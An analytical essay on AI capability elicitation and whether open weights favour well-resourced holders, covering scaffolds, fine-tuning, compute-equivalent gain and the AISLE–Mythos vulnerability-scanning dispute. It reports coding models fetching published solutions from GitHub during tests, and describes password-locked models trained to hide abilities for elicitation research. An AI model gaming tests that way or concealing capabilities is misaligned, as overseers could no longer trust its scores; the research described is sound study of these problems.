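# Capability elicitation as an advantage of well-resourced holders of AI models

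## What elicitation is and why it matters who can do it

Capability elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a trained AI model. People can word their requests better, connect the model to tools, run it inside a program that keeps it on task, train it further, or give it more computing time for each task. Two holders of the same model (a holder is anyone with a copy) can therefore get quite different results from it. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested two setups of Qwen3.6, a model that anyone can download, on 169 repair tasks from real software projects. Both setups could show the model up to 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Under the plain setup, the run stopped when the record of commands, files and error messages filled that space. Under the improved setup, the surrounding program shortened old output as space ran low and told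 the model to change course when it kept repeating a failing command. The model solved 43 tasks with the plain setup and 72 with the improved one.

A holder with enough memory for a large context window can do without the improved setup. With room for 262,144 tokens, the plain setup solved 102 tasks and the improved one 101. In the small window, where the improved setup did help, it read about 81 million tokens, compared with 38 million for the plain one, partly because it kept working on tasks where the plain setup had run out of room. Lewis ran each task only once per setup, so it is unclear how much these counts would change if the tasks were run again.

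### Weights, base models and open releases

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's output. Afterwards they stay fixed, and anyone who has the file of weights and the much shorter code for running it has the model.

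Training has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from an enormous body of text and becomes a base model. It has absorbed a great deal but only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, using example conversations, human judgements of its answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights pays none of that and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of data or tasks.

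*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, and notes that most models loosely called "open source" come without the training data or training pipeline. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, released the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Moonshot made the model by post-training the earlier Kimi K3 on tasks from hundreds of fields. The weights don't reveal those tasks, so a holder has to find out by trial which prompt formats and tools suit the model. The same article gives the file size as 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after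 heavy compression, which in practice is too large for any single consumer machine.

### The means of elicitation

Most elicitation methods change what goes into the model or what happens to its output, while fine-tuning changes its weights. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods helped as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. This factor is usually called compute-equivalent gain.

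Prompting is the cheapest elicitation method. The holder rewrites the instructions to make them clearer, or to have the model plan before it answers or split a long job into steps. This needs no extra hardware, but it does need a set of test questions and someone who knows the subject well enough to recognize wrong answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government-backed institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends tuning the prompt on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen for the final score. Otherwise the prompt comes to fit the questions rather than the task, which the guide lists among the most common and most damaging mistakes.

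The holder can also put a few solved tasks in the prompt before the new one, and the model can take from them the format and the standard of a good answer. This requires solved examples of the right kind, and they use up room in the context window, the text the model can read at once. How much they help varies. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four setups on 15 customer-service tasks, and the one with worked examples tripled the lead of a larger Claude model over a smaller one, though with so few tasks chance could explain a good part of that. The paper also repeats a warning that the official examples for another part of the same test overlap with the test's own questions, so they can give the model answers instead of showing it how to do the task.

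Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a search engine let a model take actions. A model that is poor at long multiplication, for example, can write a line of code to compute the product. To provide tools, the holder needs a computer isolated from anything valuable and some programming skill, and has to watch how the model uses the tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let their coding models reach the web. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts, and Liu and Han discarded those runs.

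A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the program that gives a model tools, a memory and a loop of actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists choices built into the scaffold, including what text the model sees, when to retry, what to summarise and when to stop. A scaffold that suits the job badly can greatly lower a model's score. On the electrical engineering problems of the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 in a free scaffold called OpenCode and 0.44 in Aider, a scaffold for editing code. Kimi K2.5 dropped much less, from 0.93 in OpenCode to 0.85 in Aider.

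A small holder can download a scaffold such as OpenCode far more easily than it can download the model that runs in it, but tuning a scaffold to a particular model takes skilled labour. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, spent two to three engineer-weeks on this for two models. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) offered the public some baseline agents and said it expected the AI laboratories to have significantly better ones.

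A holder can also run the same task several times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in four will succeed at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. That figure depends heavily on independence. A model that always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages one in four, but extra attempts don't raise its success rate. One good answer among eight is also of little use to a holder who cannot tell which it is. Test suites can check code and proof checkers can check proofs, but judging a market analysis takes an expert or a second model, and the holder has to trust that judge. Eight attempts also use about eight times as much computing as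 one.

Fine-tuning is usually the most demanding method for a holder. It requires examples of good work or tasks that a program can grade, some knowledge of machine learning, and machines that can train the model, which generally takes more memory than running it. The dataset can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The hardware requirement is harder to avoid, and Tse and colleagues say that the largest open-weight models need substantial compute and expertise even to serve. Fine-tuning on runs from one scaffold can also reduce a model's performance in another, by as much as 29 percentage points in measurements that Liu and Han cite. Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it did not know, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from abilities it already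 had.

The remaining method is to spend more on inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, often counted in tokens per task. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and holders can often set how much effort goes into those steps. More effort generally improves results but costs more, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science singles out advanced mathematics as a field where this trade-off can be especially marked. Spending more takes money or machines and hardly any skill, although skill affects how much the money achieves. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved programming task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds tested. Long runs were not a sign of success, since the median failed run produced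 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores after stated elicitation work and what it scores under a stated default setup:

gap = elicited score − default score

The size of an elicitation gap depends on which two conditions are compared, so a report needs to state both. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks when asked plainly, 50 in a free public scaffold, and 65 after a month's work by a specialist team. The team can report a gap of 45 points if the default is the plain query, or 15 if it is the public scaffold. A beginner who sets the model up wrongly and gets 8 is 57 points behind the team. All of these figures are correct, and the model's weights are the same in every case.

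Which default to use depends on the question. To measure how far a naive test understates a model, the plain query is the right starting point. To measure whether staff and money give one holder an edge over another, the fairer default is what a small holder can get from free software and a little care, which improves whenever somebody publishes a better scaffold. The choice can matter a lot. In Lewis's figures for Qwen3.6, the improved setup adds 17 percentage points in the small window and nothing in the large one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, starts from a strong default, the best open-source scaffold, and finds that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models are only 2 to 4 points higher. Starace compares the best of three scaffolds with the worst and finds a gap of up to 28 points for a single model. Because the defaults, models and tests all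 differ, these numbers do not contradict each other and should not be averaged.

Some gaps between scores come from fixing a faulty setup. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the test minimally and 73.4% when they connected it properly. Holders who run a model on their own machines face a similar problem, because overcompressed weights, a bug in the serving software or the wrong conversation template can weaken the model without any obvious sign. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking a few results against the developer's published scores. Scores also vary by chance. In other work that Liu and Han cite, ten repeats of one unchanged setup on a standard programming test differed by up to 6 points, so a gap of that size between two single runs may be due to chance.

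The elicited score is only the best that anyone has managed so far. A failed test cannot rule out a latent capability, which is an ability that is present in the model's weights but does not show in its default behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence and performance. A child, for example, may fail a test because she misunderstood the wording of the question. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. To study elicitation on models whose hidden abilities are already known, researchers build password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced them in 2024, on the grounds that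 simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do.

### Why it matters who can do it

Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, meaning that people outside a few countries and companies can develop, judge and profit from AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers keep them closed. Open weights can counter this only if the people who download them can elicit the models' capabilities. If a university with two engineers gets half as much from Kimi K3.1 Pro as a company with two hundred, the release narrows the gap between them less than it seems to, and the company benefits too. Comparisons between open and closed models don't settle how much small holders can elicit. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to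 the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, but the institute is a government body with its own elicitation protocol, not a small holder. Limits on elicitation also apply to misuse, and Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

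There are roughly three views on how much of an advantage this is. One is that elicitation favours well-resourced holders, because downloading the weights does not provide the staff, private data and machines needed to make them productive. Another is that elicitation takes few resources and spreads, since a better prompt, scaffold or fine-tuned version is easy to copy once somebody has found it. The third is that no holder knows the full extent of a model's capabilities, because even the best-funded search can miss some. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question".

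## The view that elicitation favours well-resourced holders

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the software people use to run models on their own machines, lists what is needed to run a set of weights: a registry to fetch them from, metadata and file formats that the software can read, conversion scripts, and the program that runs the model. A small holder can download most of this. Elicitation also takes engineers, subject experts, task data, test environments and computing power, which a holder cannot download. According to the first of the three views, these inputs are scarce and a few organisations hold most of them, so a release that gives everyone the same weights still leaves those organisations ahead.

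The argument is stronger if the inputs depend on one another. An engineer without test questions can't tell whether a new prompt helps, and test questions are of little use to someone who can't afford to run the model on them many times. A company that already has these inputs can also adapt quickly to each new open model, while a small holder has to start almost from nothing.

Three papers support the claim that a model's weights are one input among several, which hardly anyone disputes. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates releasing a model from making it accessible, and gives the example of an open-weight model that many researchers cannot use because it needs too much computing power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reads earlier studies of open-model platforms as evidence that computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies even where everything is open. *Commons-Governed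 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that a developer can release the finished model and still keep the capacity to produce or contest it. None of the three measures how much better a well-resourced holder does with a given set of weights.

### Complementary assets

Economists call the other inputs complementary assets, meaning things a firm needs in order to profit from an innovation, such as a factory, a distribution network or a related technology. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that such assets help determine whether the inventor, an imitator or another firm makes the money. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on why companies struggle to get value from AI, summarises his prediction that when others can imitate the core technology, the returns go to whoever controls the specialised assets around it. An open-weight model is an extreme case because others can use the model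 itself without having to imitate it.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to generative AI in 2024. They name six complementary assets:

- the computing environment for training and fine-tuning
- the capacity to serve a model to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and metrics
- large amounts of non-public training data
- the feedback that users generate, which the developer can train on

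Most of these matter for elicitation too. For example, a holder can use benchmarks to compare two scaffolds and private data as a source of fine-tuning tasks. Azoulay and colleagues also describe knowledge that stays with the people who have it. Experienced practitioners develop an intuition for settings and data problems that textbooks seldom cover. Similarly, the early spread of recombinant DNA methods depended for years on long apprenticeships with the pioneers.

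Azoulay and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion than the first view draws from their work. They predict a concentrated market among firms that build foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. They write that an open model would not by itself ensure access to complementary assets, but they mean the assets needed to build a competing foundation model. They think the prospects for competition are somewhat better in the application layer, where smaller firms fine-tune existing models and build services on them. Most elicitation takes place in that layer. They also report that outsiders produced instruction-tuned and compressed versions of Meta's Llama within a month of its weights leaking in March 2023, and that by the end of that year 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups descended from Llama. Azoulay and colleagues thus describe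 the mechanism behind the first view, but they do not hold that view about people who already have the weights.

The economic model in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the assets that complement AI into data, computing power and organisation, which covers processes, workflows and expertise in the field. It assumes that better AI raises the output elasticity of these assets, so that a 1% increase in them raises output by a larger percentage than before. Under that assumption, firms that already have more of them pull ahead as AI improves. The effect weakens, and can reverse, if open models make AI available without large investments. The paper treats this as a testable condition, which seems right. It also notes that firms can increasingly rent computing power. Organisation is harder to rent, and in the model its returns increase with AI.

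Scarcity alone doesn't show that elicitation favours well-resourced holders, because different parties may hold the different scarce assets. A hospital may have ten years of case notes and forty specialists but no machine-learning engineer, while an AI company may have the engineers but lack the notes and specialists. *The Deployment Wall* describes the specialised assets as spread across providers. In that case the hospital has something to bargain with. The view is most plausible for work such as programming, where a large AI company has the engineers, the test environments and the tasks in-house.

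Market figures offer at most weak support for this view. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* (2026), open models account for about a third of usage but capture 4% of the value. The article argues that the contest is over who controls the layer wrapped around the models. However, a similar gap would appear if open models were simply much cheaper and their users kept the benefit.

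### Open weights as a counterweight

The same reasoning applies to political power. Supporters of open weights argue that bad actors will get capable models anyway and that good ones can use open models to defend themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) reports that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, have endorsed this position. Open models provide that defence only if the defenders can elicit enough capability from them.

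In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that exclusive access to AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could help a small group take over a country. If everyone had such systems, the group would still find this hard, because others could use theirs to keep it in check. The report warns that rising costs may leave only a few projects at the frontier, and that those projects may keep their strongest models to themselves for months. Inside them, a few executives or officials may get unrestricted use while everyone else has more limited access.

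Davidson and colleagues write mainly about who can use the best models. They do not argue that two holders of the same weights would end up with unequal power, but one of their remarks comes close. They say that senior figures in a project could direct more computing power to their own uses and so strengthen the capabilities available to them. Their example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model whose score on a mathematics competition test rose from around 20% to around 80% with more computing time and the same weights. Anyone who accepts the remark has a reason to think that publishing weights would not fully remove exclusive access, since the person with the most chips could still get answers that others lack the computing power to get.

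Their remedies also go beyond open release. They want AI projects to share access to capabilities with auditors, government bodies and other independent parties, and to keep military capabilities out of wide circulation. In a note, they suggest encouraging separate organisations that specialise in fine-tuning, scaffolding and selling access to models. This is meant to divide control over AI, but such firms would also let a small holder buy elicitation it could not do itself.

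*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), a forum essay, applies the report to Anthropic's decision to give its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could repair important software first. The essay calls the decision a useful precedent for governance but objects that it lets a few private actors decide who may prepare. Releasing the withheld weights would answer this objection, but the elicitation argument concerns what would happen after the release.

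The view that elicitation favours well-resourced holders tends to overlook how capable a counterweight has to be. A city government does not need to match a national laboratory to detect a forged document or patch its own servers. Where defence is easier than attack, a holder who gets two thirds as much from the same model as its rival may still be safe. Where the stronger side can run a thousand times as many copies, better elicitation would do little to help the weaker side, because even equal skill per copy would not be enough.

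*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), takes a middle position. It says that the availability of weights alone may not be enough to bring large and lasting benefits, because those also depend on computing power, skilled people and data. It warns that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is, but also expects them to lower the barriers for small firms that build applications. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* examined submissions to the NTIA and found only one, from Mozilla, arguing that meaningful openness extends beyond the weights to documentation, data, code, licensing, governance and infrastructure.

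### Elicitation as a fixed cost

In a comment quoted by the NTIA, the research organisation RAND says that the effect of open models on competition will depend partly on whether large and small companies face different costs for fine-tuning, adapting and serving them. The costs might differ because building a scaffold costs about the same whether the holder uses it ten times or ten million times, so a holder that uses it more has a lower cost per use.

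Suppose a scaffold takes 500 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $50,000. It raises a model's success rate from 40% to 60% on tasks worth $10 each when they succeed and nothing when they fail. The gain per task is 0.20 × $10 = $2, so

break-even number of tasks = $50,000 ÷ $2 = 25,000

A company with a million such tasks spends 5 cents a task on the scaffold and comes out $1.95 million ahead. A charity with 1,000 tasks a year would need 25 years to recover the cost, so it sensibly goes without the scaffold and stays at 40%. It gets a third less from the model than the company does, even though it has the same weights and could hire the same engineer.

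The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 25,000 |
| Each success is worth $1,000 | 250 |
| The scaffold adds $1 per task in computing costs | 50,000 |
| Half of all such projects produce no gain | 50,000 on average |
| The holder adapts a free scaffold in 10 hours | 500 |

Extra computing cost is a realistic complication, since Lewis's improved setup used more tokens where it helped. Also, if a new model makes the scaffold obsolete after six months, all 25,000 tasks have to fall within that period.

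The fixed-cost argument is therefore strongest for large volumes of cheap tasks. A law firm or laboratory with a few hundred valuable problems can afford elicitation too. The bottom row weakens the first view most, because in that scenario somebody else has already paid the $50,000 and published the result. Big holders keep a lasting advantage only if the best scaffolds stay private or adapting them remains expensive.

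### AISLE's test of small models

The best-known slogan for the first view came out of an argument over software security in April 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, responded with a test. For the test, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code, and gave it to cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single query and no tools.

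All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Their results differed sharply on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained it in full and Kimi K2 explained much of it, but Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, judged the code sound. "Small" describes the group only loosely, since it included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

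Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. He divides the work into choosing which code to examine, spotting what is wrong with it, sorting real flaws from false alarms, and writing the repair. An ordinary model can do the spotting if a scaffold with built-in security expertise handles the rest. AISLE sells a system and has no frontier model, so this conclusion also promotes its business.

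Critics first objected that the models were given isolated code. In the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack. Some prompts also hinted at the kind of behaviour to consider. Fort had acknowledged both points in his post and called the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

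False alarms were a more serious problem. After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw that was no longer there in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that always answered "flawed" would also have been right in all 18 runs on the faulty code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run on both versions. Fort added the results to his post and took them as further evidence that the surrounding system has to catch such errors.

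The security company Semgrep, which sells code scanning and so also has a stake, ran a rival test for *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. On the OpenBSD file, only one of the 40 runs named the right function as its main finding. That run used Qwen 3.6-plus, one of two models that Semgrep counted as open-source, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed in all eight attempts. Results improved a great deal when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function. Semgrep meant this as a rebuttal, and it does show that the first AISLE test skipped the hardest step. But the flagship models failed at that step too, and Semgrep itself found that using other software to pick out promising code beat the plain request, which is fairly close to Fort's position.

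The best evidence that the model matters comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran first with Opus 4.6 and then with Mythos Preview. Each model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Fort did not test whether his cheap models could build working attacks, and he accepts that frontier models may have a distinct advantage at this task.

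### AISLE's reply and an outside attempt

A week after his first post, Fort answered the complaint about isolated code with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. The experiment used a deliberately simple scanner, about 1,700 lines of Python, that AISLE published for anyone to use. A model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds. Fort ran it with GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total.

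The scanner produced hundreds of findings, many of them wrong. Fort's team sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some by the time he wrote. GPT-OSS-120b found the showcased FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the file containing it, and did not report it in any of three runs on the repaired version. Fort's benchmark left out the harder OpenBSD flaw. The reply shows that cheap models can find real flaws without being told where to look, but people who could recognise a real flaw still had to choose among the results, and the $100 does not include their time.

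clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, tried the published scanner from outside the company, with two open-weight models that each fit on one consumer graphics card. The target was a part of FreeBSD with about 50 files, and all the work cost about $12 in rented computing. At first both models seemed to miss the known flaw. Repeated runs showed that this was largely bad luck: Google's Gemma found it in 17 out of 17 further scans of the file. The false alarms were harder to get rid of. Gemma's first run had left 30 findings, and when clearbluejar read all of them against the source code, one was a real defect, though not the known one. An added stage, which made the model check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, cut the 30 to 5. In a separate check, the stage kept the known flaw every time.

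This is one person's experiment on one flaw, and clearbluejar teaches a paid course on such methods. Still, it is about the most direct evidence on a small holder that the dispute offers. Money was no obstacle, and the improvement came from someone who could read 30 reports about kernel code, see why 29 were worthless, and add a new stage based on that reason.

Both sides can use AISLE's result. Against the first view, a small company did this with models that anyone can rent or download. Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, describes a few dozen people in Prague who match Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them, and points to more than 200 publicly recorded finds. Evidently this required neither capital nor a frontier model. In the first view's favour, Fort credits expertise that the company spent years building. By Teece's logic, if the model is no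 longer scarce, the advantage passes to whoever has the system, and a town council or a two-person charity has neither the system nor the people to build one. AISLE has a small staff, but they have a great deal of the security expertise that mattered here. Large companies can also put their own systems around better models, and by Fort's account Anthropic's scaffold already resembles AISLE's.

A published scaffold narrows this gap only to the extent that it works well. Fort tried the free scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful, and he expects that it would miss many of the company's more complex finds. The rest of AISLE's know-how is in the product it sells.

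## The view that elicitation is cheap and spreads

The second view is that elicitation methods spread easily, while very few organisations can train a frontier model. A good prompt, scaffold or training recipe takes work to discover, but other holders of the model only have to copy it. For example, anyone can download AISLE's free scanner, improve it and publish the result. If this is right, the weights are the scarce part, and a developer that releases them passes on most of the model's power.

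The cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that final runs make up less than half of what developers spend on computing for research. Someone who downloads the weights benefits from the rest of that spending too.

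Copying a recipe saves money in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few training runs. The team behind Tülu 3, a published recipe, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small model. A holder who follows the recipe can skip most of them but still has to run some, because the best settings differ between base models.

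The methods are also easy to find. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes 48 techniques for changing a trained model, some of which adjust only a small part of the weights. Its search covered the manuals of free toolkits as well as the academic literature, because new techniques often appear in manuals and on developers' blogs months or years before a formal paper.

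### A coding agent for $2,000

A recent example is *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters into a coding agent. They had three researchers and 32 graphics processors, and put the cost of generating the data and training the model at $2,000. The agent solved 54.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks from real software projects.

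Most of the saving came from a cheaper way to make training examples. Earlier methods planted bugs in a program and ran its tests to check each repair, so they needed a working test suite for every program. Shen and colleagues instead have a stronger "teacher" model make some change to a program, starting from a function picked at random, and write a description of the change. The teacher then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. If the first attempt produced the set of changed lines *P*₁ and the second produced *P*₂, the score is

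*r* = |*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂| ÷ |*P*₁|

which is the share of the original lines that the second attempt recovered. Attempts that score well enough become training examples, and nobody has to run a test. About 8,000 examples from a single codebase, at a cost of $1,300, were enough for the small model to match or beat its teacher on that codebase. A company could do this with private code that no AI developer has seen.

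Shen and colleagues released the code, the model and 200,000 examples, so the next team doesn't have to repeat their research. That team still needs a teacher model, and the student model can rarely do much better than its teacher. Where no stronger model exists, Shen and colleagues expect further progress may require reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. They found this hard to attempt with a team of their size.

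### Compute-equivalent gain

The best-known figures for this view come from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare methods that researchers had tested on different tasks. (Davidson later co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups.) Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress, so they converted both into training compute, in four steps:

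1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute *C*, without the method.
2. Measure its performance *p*\* with the method.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the method would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide the two: compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*.

A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as five times the training compute would have. The third step is hard because nobody trains a large model just to measure the gain. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the method beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain.

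They sorted the methods into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives six of their examples, all from 2023 or earlier. It shows one-time cost as a share of the original training compute, and running cost as a multiple of what it costs to run the model without the method.

| Method | Kind | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
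|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: learns to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Chain of thought: reasons step by step before answering | Prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| LATS: searches through possible actions and reflects on failures | Scaffolding | over 10 on programming | none | about 80× |
| Verifier: rates 100 answers and submits the best | Solution choice | over 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200× |
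| Minerva: fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1× |
| Orca: fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | Data | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1× |

Toolformer shows how the calculation works. It is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, built on the earlier GPT-J, whose training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Teaching it to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ more, or roughly 0.1%. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. So

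gain > (3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

On general question answering, the model beat a different model that used about seven times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a sevenfold increase in compute. In translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translation system.

A gain of 20 measures how far a holder can improve on its own plain use of a model. It doesn't mean that a small holder with tools overtakes a large one, because GPT-3 had no calculator in this comparison and anyone who held it could have given it one. The case for the second view therefore depends more on the cost columns than on the gains. A larger gain also leaves a holder who fails to copy the method further behind.

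### Weaknesses in the 2023 figures

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published scores instead of running experiments, and those researchers had reason to pick tests on which their methods did well. The gain is also very large wherever extra training hardly helps, because *C*′ then has to be very large. For Minerva, a curve fitted to the scores implied a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics test, and 1.2 million when the model also produced many solutions and submitted the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues found some of these numbers implausible. They gave no figure for many scaffolds, because a model without one can't do the task however much training it has had.

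The estimate for chain of thought fell sharply with better data. The figure of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models. Google had trained the largest of these on too little text for its size, which made it easier for a smaller model to match. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data on newer models and eight other tests. The gain was 1.2 to 2 on seven of them, and could not be calculated on the eighth because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. These tests involved less mathematics, which explains part of the drop.

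Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more training tends to improve it at almost everything. A holder who wants a better model all round would have to use many methods together, and nobody knows how their gains combine. If the gains multiplied, ten methods with a gain of 5 each would have a total gain of almost ten million, which is hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, and one of their cases, the 2022 programming model AlphaCode, is consistent with this. Its developers added six methods in turn to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but two of the methods produced almost all of the increase, and the last one lowered the score slightly. All six together had a gain of about 6.

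The study's figures cover computing but not labour. One of the methods that used the least compute was fine-tuning a verifier to check each step of a solution. This took about 0.001% of the original training compute, but it also required 800,000 human judgements. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. A holder can reuse these judgements if they are available to download, but has to pay for new ones if nobody else has labelled its tasks. AI models that could make the judgements, or build scaffolds themselves, would reduce the labour needed.

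A small percentage of a frontier training run can still be a lot of money. Davidson and colleagues put the computing for GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. For a run that costs ten times as much, the same shares come to $5 million and $50,000. The shares may shrink, however. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so when a holder fine-tunes a whole model the one-time share is simply

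fine-tuning tokens ÷ original training tokens

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser in 2021, was fine-tuned on at most 25 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the 300 billion used to pretrain GPT-3. The same fine-tuning would be a smaller fraction for a model pretrained on more text.

Running costs are harder to dismiss. If a plain answer costs one cent and one chosen by the verifier costs $2, someone with forty hard questions pays only $80, but a business with a million routine ones pays $2 million instead of $10,000. While the fixed cost of building a scaffold favours heavy users, running costs favour whoever can afford more computing per task.

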